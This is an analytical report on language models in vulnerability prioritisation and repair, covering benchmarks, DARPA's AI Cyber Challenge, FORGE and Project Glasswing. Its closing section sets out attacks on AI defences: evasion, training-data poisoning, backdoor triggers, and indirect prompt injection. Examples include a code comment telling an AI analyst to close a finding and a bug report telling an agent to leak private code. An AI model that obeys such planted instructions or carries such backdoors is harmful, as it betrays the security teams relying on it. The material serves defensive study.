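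Some flaws are also missing from exploitation records because their owners patched them before anyone attacked. In a calculation of efficiency, each of those patches counts as wasted work.

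## Benchmark tests of language models that rank vulnerabilities

A vulnerability's EPSS score and CVSS base score are the same for every organisation, so organisations still have to add facts about their own systems and business. Language models might be able to help with this because they can process a description of a company or the source code of a program.

### What the model reads and returns

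A ranking system that uses a language model usually starts from a scanner's finding. Ordinary software fetches the CVE description, perhaps with the vendor's advisory, and puts it in the prompt. It may add facts about the organisation, such as what the affected machine does. The model then assigns a priority or answers fixed questions, such as those in SSVC, and a short program turns the answers into an action. Fixed questions make mistakes easier to find, because an analyst can see which answer led to the action.

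A more ambitious system lets the model search the organisation's own code. *VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a project that includes an outdated copy of Pillow, a Python library for handling images. That copy has a flaw in a function that evaluates mathematical expressions. The project only opens images and makes thumbnails, so it never calls that function and the flaw does not affect it. A scanner that only compares version numbers would still report the flaw.

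Language models look much weaker than EPSS at predicting which vulnerabilities will be exploited. Empirical Security's *Benchmarking LLMs on the Vulnerability Prioritization Task* compares them for a team that can fix 10% of all CVEs. EPSS reached about 80% coverage, Gemini 2.5 about 35%, and GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 about 20%. Picking CVEs at random would give 10%. The language models also used only a few distinct scores, which left many vulnerabilities tied. The models tested are old, and Empirical Security trains EPSS and sells a rival product, but the gap is wide. A likely cause is that EPSS is trained on records of attacks, which CVE descriptions don't contain.

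### Four models and four SSVC questions

*Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four fairly cheap language models answer SSVC questions. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. The test used 384 CVEs for which CISA's Vulnrichment programme had published answers to three of the questions.

The answer to the fourth question, about harm to the organisation's mission and to people, depends on the organisation. The researchers therefore told the model that it worked for one of three imaginary employers: a country's only electricity generator (high harm), a supermarket chain (medium) or a small-town leisure centre (low).

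The tests also used twelve ways of writing the prompt. Some gave only instructions, and others included one or more solved examples. The rest told the model to reason step by step, plan first, criticise its own draft, choose its most frequent answer or play a role. Each model handled 41,472 queries (384 CVEs × 12 prompts × 3 employers × 3 repeats).

The table shows each model's best result on each question. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, and 1 is a perfect score.

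| Question | Possible answers | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek R1 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is anyone exploiting the flaw? | No evidence; public proof-of-concept; active attacks | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Can attackers automate the attack? | No; yes | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| How much control does it give? | Partial; total | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| How much harm to the mission and to people? | Low; medium; high | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

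The models scored best on exploitation, which is largely a matter of looking up facts, and the prompts included information on exploit status. A team could answer that question more reliably by checking the KEV catalogue. The automation question needs more judgement, and CISA's deadlines depend partly on the answer. On harm, only Gemini beat the score of about 0.33 expected from random guessing among three equally common answers.

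Solved examples greatly helped some models. GPT-4o mini scored 0.16 on exploitation with instructions alone and 0.63 with examples of worked reasoning, while Claude 3 Haiku scored slightly lower with the examples than without them. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 all struggled to assess CVSS metrics without examples and improved consistently with them.

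The researchers then ran each set of answers through the SSVC tree, which has four outcomes in this older version. "Track" and "Track*" mean fixing the flaw on the normal update schedule, "Attend" means fixing it sooner, and "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible. The next table compares the models' outcomes with those from CISA's labels.

| Model | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough | No usable answer |
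|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 54% | 19% | 12% | 16% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | 43% | 5% | 24% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 21% | 29% | 2% | 47% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 19% | 64% | 2% | 15% |

All four models tended to rate vulnerabilities as more urgent than they were. The missing answers are less worrying, because the prompts offered "unknown" as a reply when the model lacked information, and a person can take over those cases. The correct outcome was "Track" about 79% of the time, so a program that always printed "Track" would have been more accurate than every model. This comparison shows how little the models added, although the program itself would be useless because it would miss every emergency.

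The models also made little use of the local context. By CISA's labels, 3% of the flaws deserved more than plain "Track" at the leisure centre, compared with 51% at the electricity company. Gemini rated 20% of the flaws above plain "Track" for the leisure centre and only 25% for the electricity company. Claude 3 Haiku chose "Act" for about 62% of the flaws whichever employer the prompt described.

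### What too many urgent labels do to a queue

Suppose the supermarket chain has 1,000 new findings and can fix 50 a week. At the rates in this study, CISA would label 21 of them "Act", which the team could fix in just over two working days, while GPT-4o mini would label 443 "Act".

Even if all 21 real emergencies are among the 443, a team that works through the 443 in no particular order will fix about two of the 21 in the first week. The average emergency will wait between four and five weeks, and the last could wait nearly nine. Most will still be open after a month, even though the model rated none of them harmless.

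Over-prediction does this damage because the scale has a highest label. On an open-ended scale, a model could add the same amount to every flaw's score without changing the order. With four labels, flaws that belong lower down end up in "Act" with the real emergencies. The team then needs a second way to sort them, and EPSS is an obvious choice. In that case the language model has mainly divided the list in two, which a simpler rule might do equally well.

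### Severity scores from text

Research on CVSS scoring has used larger samples and some newer models. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six models could determine the eight metrics that make up a base score from the descriptions of more than 31,000 CVEs. GPT-5 did best overall. It was right 89% of the time about whether an attack needs a user to do something, compared with 63% for always choosing the most common answer. On attack complexity, it was right 84.7% of the time, barely above the 83.9% baseline. The models tended to fail on the same CVEs, often because the description left out necessary facts, and combining their answers helped only slightly.

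Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) report in *Narratives Mislead* that GPT-5 averaged about 79% accuracy per metric in that test. A vulnerability's score depends on all eight metrics, and if the errors were independent, the model would get all eight right only about 15% of the time (0.79 to the eighth power). Errors on the same vulnerability probably occur together, so the true figure should be higher, but many scores would still contain a mistake.

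Feng and colleagues' own test used full reports from a bug bounty platform, where companies pay outside researchers for finding flaws. Eight mostly older models scored 240 reports whose severity the company and the researcher had already agreed on. At best, a model chose the right severity level for 49.6% of the reports, while always answering "medium" would have been right for 39.2%. Under every prompt, the models scored at least 45% of the reports too high. When the prompt included a solved example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports.

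The researchers examined four reports closely and found three recurring mistakes. The models treated damage that "could" follow as damage the report had shown. They treated severe damage as evidence that the attack had crossed from one security authority into another, which CVSS counts separately. When a report omitted a fact, they scored the vulnerability as if the worst case were true. All three mistakes raise scores, and the third helps explain the missing low scores, since a low score requires some confidence that nothing worse is possible.

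Some of this persists in a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, which scored a report about a website that let users change an account's e-mail address without entering a password. The model inferred that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed, and gave the flaw 6.1. When it was given a summary that separated observed effects from claimed ones, it lowered the score to 4.2. But both scores lie between the two official ones, 3.5 from the NVD and 8.1 from the bounty platform, and a good analyst might make the same inference. The case shows that wording can change a current model's score, but one report can't show how often its scores are too high.

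### Whether the program ever runs the flawed code

VEX-Bench is the strongest recent test of local context. Shi and colleagues, several of whom work at the software company Red Hat, collected 75 cases in which an open-source project depended on a component with a known flaw. Annotators with security experience spent about half an hour on each case and judged that the flaw affected the project in 22 of them. Nine models released in 2026 then assessed the same cases, with access to the source code and the web but no prepared advisory.

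The table gives results for four of the models, averaged over three runs and converted into numbers of cases, and for two ordinary scanners.

| Tool | Affected projects missed, of 22 | False alarms, of 53 | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 2 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6 | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 5 | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10 | 3 | 82% |
| Trivy | 9 | 37 | 39% |
| OSV-Scanner | 5 | 45 | 33% |

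The language models were much more accurate than the scanners. OSV-Scanner flagged 62 projects, of which 17 were affected, while Claude Opus 4.6 flagged about 25, of which 19 were affected. GPT-5.5 cost about $1.08 per case and DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost less than $0.08. Older tools that trace which functions a program calls were also less accurate than the language models. On the 30 cases in the Go language, the better of two such tools was right 47% of the time.

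For seven of the nine models, missed affected projects outnumbered false alarms; the reverse was true only for the two Claude models. In Feng and colleagues' test, by contrast, the models assumed the worst when information was missing, and their errors ran mainly towards urgency. The instructions in the newer test may partly explain the difference, since they told the model to go through a list of reasons why the project might be safe, stop at the first that applied, and answer "vulnerable" only if none did. A team can probably shift the balance of errors by deciding what the model should assume when evidence is missing.

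Misses are the more serious error for patching, because a team that closed every finding GPT-5.5 judged harmless would leave about a quarter of the affected projects unpatched. The models were less reliable about reasons than about verdicts. GPT-5.5 gave the annotators' reason or verdict in 78% of cases, but Shi and colleagues reviewed five of its errors of one common type and found its explanation defensible in four.

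A system can rely less on a model's judgement if the model produces something a computer can check. In *FIKA* (Gamage, Ben Chaaben and colleagues, 2026), a model writes code meant to reach a particular call to an outside library, and the system runs it. The code reached 609 of 1,465 calls that earlier tests had not covered. A successful run proves that the program can reach the call, though the call may still be impossible to exploit. A failed run does little to show that the call is unreachable.

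### Are the 2025 weaknesses still there?

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the SSVC test with current models, so the clearest finding of 2025 is also the one most likely to be out of date. On the related task of judging reachability, 2026 models are accurate enough to save a team a lot of work, and over-prediction is no longer universal. These models can evidently use local context when it is source code. Nobody has tested whether they can judge what an outage would mean for a supermarket or a power company, which depends on facts that may not be written down anywhere.

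All these results also depend on labels that people dispute. The NVD and the bounty platform disagreed on three of the four reports that Feng and colleagues examined. Jafarikhah and colleagues cite a figure of 68% for the share of people who contradict themselves when they rate the same flaw twice. In VEX-Bench, five annotators first labelled 15 cases independently and reached an agreement of 0.667 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After the annotators agreed on common rules, reviewers confirmed 88% of the initial labels. A model that scored 100% on labels like these would partly be reproducing the annotators' habits.

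Some labels are wrong. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight security benchmarks and confirmed errors in 238 of the 998 answers they checked. The overall error rate must be lower, since they checked only answers that most models had disagreed with. They also found that the way a test is run can matter more than the model. One benchmark cut off a model's output at the first line break, before it had given an answer, and correcting this raised the model's score by 86 percentage points.

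Another possible problem is that a model may have seen a well-known CVE and its score in training. Jafarikhah and colleagues withheld the CVE numbers, but a distinctive description can still identify a famous flaw. The available evidence does not suggest that memorisation explains the results, however. *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) found that models tended to do better on flaws published after their training data ended. Memorisation would produce the opposite pattern, and the newer records may have been easier. Shi and colleagues asked two models to complete the text of 19 public code changes behind their cases and got only one match, in a passage that repeated the title the researchers had supplied.

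The larger gap is between what benchmarks measure and the work analysts do. Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization*, reviewed 23 studies and found none that measured whether a model's explanations changed analysts' decisions. Only seven of the studies had published their code, data or prompts. The reviewers also note that developers train most models to score a flaw in general, not to rank it for a particular machine.

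None of these tests included an attacker. Al Haddad and colleagues assumed that nobody had tampered with their vulnerability data, and VEX-Bench used ordinary public projects. The closest thing to an interested party was the bounty hunter, whose reward usually grows with severity. The bounty hunter's statements about what "could" happen were enough to raise scores. An average over ordinary cases is also a poor guide to deliberate manipulation, because an attacker can try many wordings and use the one that works.

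## Field results of AI that confirms and repairs flaws

After flaws are ranked, someone still has to check whether each one is real and write the repair, and AI systems now do a good deal of both. The evidence on how well they do this comes from a competition with planted flaws, an experiment on 603 published CVEs, and companies' reports on their own programmes. The company reports are the hardest for outsiders to check.

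### The repair loop

A repair agent is a language model that can edit code and run programs. It works on a private copy of the software and repeats the same steps until a patch passes or the budget runs out.

In the remote-access gateway from the first section, a malformed request runs commands before anyone has logged in. The agent sends that request to its own copy of the gateway to see whether the commands run. It then traces the request through the code to the mistake, edits the code, rebuilds the program, runs the project's tests and sends the malformed request again. If a step fails, the error message goes back into the model's prompt for another attempt. A patch that passes goes to a human reviewer, although some products let customers skip the review.

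| Step | What success shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the flaw | The attack works on this copy, with these settings | Defences on the real machine; a failed attempt does not show that the code is safe |
| Locate the cause | The suspect code lies on the attack's path | An earlier mistake that led to the visible failure; the same mistake elsewhere |
| Write and build the patch | The new code is valid | Whether it does the right thing |
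| Run the tests | The behaviour that the tests cover still works | Everything that has no test |
| Repeat the exploit | This exploit now fails | Variants of it; a feature that "resists" attack because the patch broke it |
| Human review | A person who knows the code saw no fault | Subtle errors, especially when the queue is long |

A bad patch can pass every automatic check. For example, the agent might make the gateway reject any request containing the exact characters used in the proof-of-concept. The exploit would fail and the tests would pass, but an attacker could get in by changing one character. A patch that rejected all long requests would lock out staff with long passwords, but it could still pass if no test used one. *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes a system of repair agents, uses the word "plausible" for patches that merely stop the exploit and pass the tests, and distinguishes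 them from correct ones. The agent can produce such a patch by accident, and an attacker who writes some of what the agent reads may also try to cause one.

### A competition with planted flaws

The AI Cyber Challenge, which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2023 to 2025, tested whether AI could handle the whole process of finding and patching flaws without a human reviewer. Teams built systems to do this in real open-source software and could not intervene once their systems were installed. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account, the final had three unscored practice rounds and one scored round.

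For the scored round, the organisers planted 70 new flaws in 54 million lines of code, so they knew how many there were to find, which nobody knows for ordinary software. They also checked the submitted patches by hand afterwards, so a patch that only looked correct was not enough.

The teams found 54 of the 70 flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. A patch took 45 minutes on average. These results combine all the finalists' work, so any one system probably did worse.

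In the presentation, the shares are 77% found and 61% patched, but DARPA's results page gives 86% and 68%. The higher figures match 54 and 43 out of 63 flaws, so the agency may have left seven of the planted flaws out of the total. The results page also describes the 68% as a share of the flaws identified, which cannot be right if the teams patched 43 of 54, or about 80%. On either count, the systems had improved a lot since the semi-final a year earlier, when the shares were 37% and 25% according to the results page.

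DARPA's best-known figure is a cost of about $152 per successful task. This is much less than the cost of a repaired flaw, because a "task" could also be an input that triggers a flaw or a correct verdict on another tool's report, and several teams could succeed at the same task. The finalists spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models and patched 43 planted flaws and 11 real ones, which is about $6,600 per patched flaw. A single team would have spent less, since the seven systems duplicated one another's work, but it would also have patched fewer flaws.

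The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, six in C programs and 12 in Java, according to *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* by ARPA-H, a US health research agency that helped to run the competition. They produced 11 patches for these flaws, all in Java. Six flaws are too few to show that the systems were bad at repairing C, but C programs manage their own memory, which may make them harder to repair because a memory mistake can do damage far from its source. The systems had no working exploit for three of the 11 patches, so they could not confirm those repairs by repeating the attack.

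These results are more than a year old. Language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic benchmark for finding flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The competition is still the best public evidence on complete, unattended repair, because the organisers knew the correct answers and had no product to sell.

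### Confirming flaws for $1.50 each

Shaikh (2026), in *FORGE*, tested whether AI can confirm flaws, but not whether it can repair them. FORGE is a system of five AI agents built at the software company Dynatrace. It attacks a small web application that includes the vulnerable version of a software package, rather than the original product. One agent gathers public information about a CVE, a second writes the application, a third plans the attack, a fourth carries it out, and the fifth writes rules for detecting it.

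A separate language model rates how far each attack got on four levels: no evidence, flaw triggered, serious effect (such as stolen data) and full compromise. It bases its rating on the application's responses and files and ignores the attacking agent's own assessment, which may exaggerate its success. In a check of 91 ratings, 92% had clear supporting evidence.

FORGE built a working application for 424 of 603 CVEs and triggered the flaw in 409, or 67.8% of the total. In 295 cases the attack had a serious effect, and in 33 it took over the application completely. The average cost was $1.50 per CVE. At that price, testing the roughly 100,000 CVEs published by mid-November 2026 would cost about $150,000, but FORGE could not handle them all. The experiment covered open-source web software and libraries, and left out memory-corruption flaws in C and C++.

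Shaikh then compared the results with the CVEs' EPSS and CVSS scores. FORGE succeeded on 68.6% of CVEs with an EPSS below 0.001 and on 62.5% of those at 0.1 or above, and its success rate varied as little across CVSS bands. Shaikh concludes that the scores measure properties unrelated to this kind of exploitability.

That may be true, but the flat result is not evidence against EPSS, because the design left little room for any other result. FORGE triggered the flaw in 96.5% of the applications it built, so the overall rate of 68% mostly reflects how often the build worked. Builds failed for 74% of the CVEs in Rust and only 6% of those in PHP, a difference that has nothing to do with risk. FORGE also made its applications easy to attack, with no login and with data worth stealing. And EPSS is meant to predict whether attackers will try to use a flaw, which depends on much more than whether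 they can.

FORGE is more useful as a cheap way to show that a flaw in a package can do harm in at least one program. A team would still need to know whether its own program uses the flawed part, the question VEX-Bench tested. A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a success, because FORGE may have written the wrong application. A rival system, CVE-GENIE, rebuilds the original project instead, and had reproduced 316 of the same 603 CVEs. FORGE succeeded on 182 of the other 287, so the two methods together confirmed 498, or 83%.

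### Project Glasswing

The largest deployment so far is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026. About 50 partners received access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software, and Anthropic used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outsiders can follow only the open-source part. Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of totals and a ledger with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Each entry starts as little more than a cryptographic fingerprint of the finding, which lets anyone check later that the published details have not changed.

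The May figures below come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and from a copy of the dashboard's text in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026). The last row is a separate count by VulnCheck.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
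| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Published CVEs, VulnCheck's count | 126 (mid-year) | 442 (9 November) |

The security writer Bruce Schneier criticised these results as early as June, complaining that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls 37,966 findings and 217 fixes "a staggering failure". It adds that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and early November, and that attackers had exploited just two of the 442 CVEs.

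VulnCheck copied the numbers correctly but misread some of them. The 217 are ledger entries with the status "fixed". KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two accounts, points out that the dashboard's total of 629 patched flaws includes those 217. The dashboard's total was 421 in September, so by that measure maintainers had patched 208 more flaws in two months. VulnCheck is right, though, that two public counts of fixes from the same company should not differ by a factor of three.

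The patch rate depends even more on which flaws are counted. A candidate is any crash or suspected flaw that the model reports, before anyone has checked it. Of the flaws that had reached maintainers by November, 12% had patches, up from 6% in May. The share is still low for several reasons.

#### Waiting for review and disclosure

By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the candidates, or about 17%, and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic reported only 1,862 of the confirmed candidates to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates or already known, and Anthropic says it has not had the capacity to report others. It also sent maintainers 3,225 reports that the firms had not reviewed, often because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings.

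The next delay is deliberate, because Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before making it public. In May, it expected many more patches to arrive within that window. By November, some serious flaws had passed the deadline, but Anthropic had not published them and gave their maintainers another 30 days.

For flaws reported from January 2027, the disclosure window will shrink to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others, according to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The window is shrinking because different models increasingly find the same flaws, which makes a flaw less likely to stay secret for three months. This is a sensible response, but it puts more pressure on maintainers, some of whom had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

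#### Fixes without a CVE

The number of CVEs is a poor measure of how many flaws maintainers have fixed, because maintainers decide whether to announce a security fix. Some publish an advisory on the code-hosting site GitHub and never request a CVE, and others release the fix without comment. By November, findings in the ledger had received 503 GitHub advisories but only 230 CVE records, and some had both. VulnCheck's count of 442 is higher than the ledger's 230 because VulnCheck also searches CVE credits, changes to the Linux kernel and other public records for flaws credited to Anthropic.

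#### Duplicates

VulnCheck counted more than 1,600 ledger entries marked as duplicates, up from two in September. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so these entries mostly show that the model reported the same flaw more than once and that Anthropic was slow to notice, since it had to lower some of its published totals in November. VulnCheck instead took them as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic withheld them. There is better evidence for that worry in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), which found that 18 flaws in the ledger in September already had patches when Anthropic reported them.

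#### False and exaggerated findings

The outside firms rejected about 6% of the findings they reviewed. The resulting "true positive" rate of 94% is generous, because it counts real bugs that someone had already reported or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. The programme also prioritises findings that look serious, so the reviewed findings are not a random sample, and the rate may be lower among the 83% not reviewed.

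Maintainers can judge AI findings much less favourably. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, published 34 reports from Anthropic's newer service, which sends findings without human review. According to VulnCheck, they decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to judge nine. One project may be unusual, but these results are far below 94%.

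Overrated severity is a more general problem. Among findings that both had rated by September, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity levels, while maintainers put 51.3% there. By May, the outside firms and Anthropic had examined 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical, and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved the rating. Language models thus overrate the severity of flaws in practice much as they did in the benchmarks, even when they have the source code. A maintainer who sorts by the model's ratings will find many less serious flaws near the top of the list.

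### Who has to write the patch

Patching has gone much faster where companies search their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release of Firefox while testing Mythos. Users of Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model that is less capable than Mythos at this work. According to Anthropic, patching is faster in these cases because a company can assign its own engineers to its code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

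These are the vendor's figures, and they do not include how many patches the model wrote, how many users edited, or how many later needed correcting. But the explanation fits the other evidence. A patch took 45 minutes in the DARPA competition, while a serious Mythos finding in open-source software took two weeks on average to patch, not counting flaws that are still unpatched. Writing the code is probably a small part of those two weeks, because the maintainer also has to understand the report, decide whether the change is safe and prepare a release.

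Checking findings before reporting them also seems to help. KIberblick's publisher runs a small AI search for flaws, which verifies each one and attaches reproducible evidence. It has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, and 80% of them now have fixes. That figure is also self-reported, and 120 reports are much easier to handle than 5,000. Still, it suggests that maintainers will act on AI findings when the evidence is good and the number is manageable.

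Anthropic's "patched" column counts fixes that maintainers have released. Machines running the software may still be vulnerable, because a fix protects them only after users install it.

### Outages and hurried patches

Installing patches faster can itself cause disruption. Officials linked some of the US outages of mid-November 2026 to the rush to fix AI-found flaws. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that patching was at times causing "short-term disruption", according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Banks and the National Security Agency reportedly also blamed hurried fixes (Stanciuc, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes for AI-found flaws*, 2026).

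The causes given for individual outages support this only in part. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration halted flights nationwide on 13 November after workers replacing copper wire with fibre-optic cable flooded the network with data and overwhelmed an older system. That was maintenance, not a security patch. JPMorgan Chase blamed a "software bug" and Apple an "internal update", either of which may or may not have involved a patch. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that the outages were separate and came from "maintenance and technical changes", a much broader category than patching.

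Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News that no one had "fully explained anything". A link to patching is plausible for some of the outages and doubtful for the flight stoppage, but it has not been proven for any of them.

The growing number of patches would probably cause more outages even if patches were as good as ever. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. If each fix had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a serious interruption somewhere, 60 fixes a month would cause one about every 17 months, while 1,200 would cause more than one a month on average. The risk per fix is made up, and real updates bundle many fixes together, but a rise in outages is still poor evidence that patches have got worse. Installing many changes at once would add to the risk, because teams would have less time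 to test each one.

The officials were talking about flaws that AI had found, and people may have written most of the repairs, so none of this shows that AI wrote a faulty patch. No one seems to have published how often AI-written patches prove faulty after release. DARPA's headline results count the flaws that teams repaired and leave out the patches that failed. Companies report how many flaws they have patched, but not how many of those patches they later withdrew or corrected.

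A useful study would follow AI-written and human-written patches for similar flaws over several months, recording which patches broke something and which a modified attack could bypass. Incomplete patches are easy to overlook because they cause no outage, and a scanner that checks version numbers will report the flaw as fixed.

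## What theory says an attacker can gain by manipulating AI defences

An attacker may manipulate an AI defence to make something harmless look urgent (inflation), make something dangerous look harmless (suppression), or make the tool act for the attacker (hijacking). How much the attacker gains from each depends on how the tool turns data into a judgement and what its owner does with the result. Much of this can be worked out with simple theory before anyone runs an experiment.

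### Four methods of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI. The taxonomy classifies an attack by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Four of its classes matter most in vulnerability management.

Evasion means changing an input so that an already trained model misjudges it. For example, a contributor to an open-source project might rewrite a flawed function so that a trained detector no longer flags it, even though the flaw remains.

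Poisoning means planting false data that a model later learns from. It can make the model worse at everything, or only on cases the attacker has chosen. Since EPSS learns from logged attacks, someone could stage attacks on decoy computers using obscure flaws, and the next version of the model might overestimate how likely similar flaws are to be exploited.

A backdoor, planted by poisoning, makes a model err only when a hidden trigger is present. For example, an attacker might add samples of flawed code to a public training set, label them all "safe" and give them all the same odd variable name. A detector trained on them could then classify as safe any code that uses the name. This is the only attack in the taxonomy that requires the attacker to influence both the training data and the later input.

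In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in data that a language model reads while doing a task for someone else. This is possible because these models receive instructions and data through the same channel. For example, an attacker might add a comment to a software package claiming that the security team has already reviewed the code and instructing an AI analyst to close the finding.

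| Method | Inflation | Suppression | Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Fake exploit code raises the score of a harmless flaw | A rewritten function gets past a flaw detector | Little scope, since a classifier returns only a score or a label |
| Poisoning | Staged attacks teach a model to overrate some flaws | False examples teach a model that a dangerous pattern is safe | A code-writing model learns to suggest insecure repairs |
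| Backdoor | A trigger makes a model rate any flaw as critical | A trigger makes a detector pass flawed code | A trigger makes a repair agent add a new flaw |
| Indirect prompt injection | A bug report tells the model to rate it as critical | A code comment tells the model to dismiss a finding | A bug report tells an agent to send private code to a stranger |

Evasion and poisoning overlap. A false post about a CVE can change the next day's score without affecting the model, which is a kind of evasion. If the post is still in the data when the developers next train the model, it also becomes poisoning. With EPSS, a false post could change a score overnight, but an attacker might have to wait many months for it to affect a newly trained version.

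An attacker's gain from hijacking an AI agent depends mainly on the agent's permissions. If the agent can only write summaries, the attacker can use it to mislead its owner. If it can also change code or send messages, the attacker can use it to do those things too.

### Evasion as a search

Suppose a detector converts a file x into a list of features, φ(x), and computes a score, f(φ(x)). It raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold τ. The attacker has a set T of changes he is able to make, and solves this problem:

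Choose t from T to make f(φ(t(x))) as small as possible, provided that t(x) still does its malicious job.

He can stop as soon as the score falls below τ. For inflation, he makes the score as large as possible instead.

Most early research on evasion used images, where it is fairly easy to find a change that fools the model. A pixel can take any value from 0 to 255, and slightly altering pixels still leaves a valid picture. An attacker who knows the model can calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel's value. Software is harder to alter because one wrong byte can stop a program from running. The features a model uses to classify software also can't usually be converted back into a program. An attacker may work out that his malware's score would drop if a certain network function were absent, but the malware may need that function to steal anything.

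*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) lists four constraints on such an attack. The attacker must be able to make the change, the altered program must keep its function, and the program must look plausible to a person who inspects it. The change must also survive any clean-up before the model sees the file, such as the removal of unused code. Changes also have side effects. Code copied from a harmless program brings all its features with it, and some of these may raise the score.

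No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the attacker has to rely on tests and, like a repair agent, can end up with a program that passes them but fails in use.

Attackers can often make larger changes to software than to images. An altered image often has to fool a person as well as a model, so the change must be small. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) points out that the victim of malware never looks at its bytes. Attackers can therefore add as much useless material as they like. Software limits the kind of change more than the amount, so a defence that guarantees correct answers only for small changes is of little use against them.

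### Poisoning as a choice of training data

In poisoning, the attacker's choice comes before training. Let D be the honest training data and P the false points, of which he can afford at most k. Training produces the model θ(P) that fits D and P together with the least error. The attacker's problem is:

Choose P, with at most k points, to make the harm done by θ(P) as large as possible.

"Harm" can mean errors on every input, on one chosen flaw, or only on inputs that contain a trigger. The problem is hard because one optimisation is nested inside another, so each new choice of the false data P requires retraining the model. An attacker who can't see the real system usually trains a substitute and hopes that false data that works on the substitute will also work on the real system.

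*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) describes *StingRay*, an attack that can do this without false labels. The attacker starts with examples that resemble his target but already have the label he wants for it. He changes a few of their features to make them more like the target, discards any example that noticeably damages the model as a whole, and repeats this until the substitute model misclassifies the target.

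One of the systems the paper considers predicts exploits from Twitter posts. The attacker can't create new vulnerability records in this system, so he has to change the features of existing ones. To hide the gateway flaw from the first section, he might pick similar flaws that nobody exploits and post about them in the words people use for dangerous ones. Those flaws would still be correctly labelled "not exploited". But the model would learn that such posts are weak evidence of exploitation, and might give the gateway flaw a lower score when real warnings about it appear.

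### A list of 1,000 findings

The damage from a false score also depends on what the team does with its list. Suppose a team has 1,000 findings, each a different flaw, and can fix 100 this month. Attackers will exploit 14 of the 1,000 if they stay open. These numbers are invented but realistic. Fourteen in 1,000 matches VulnCheck's ratio of newly exploited to newly published flaws for early 2026. Fixing 10% in a month is also ordinary. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of hundreds of companies in which the median company fixed 15.5% of its open flaws a month and a quarter fixed less than 6.6%.

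*Compute-Budgeted Exploitability Evidence Graphs for Prospective Vulnerability Triage* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) measures a ranking by its recall at K, which is its coverage within the first K places. Here K is 100, so a ranking that puts ten of the 14 in the first 100 places has a recall of 10/14, or 71%.

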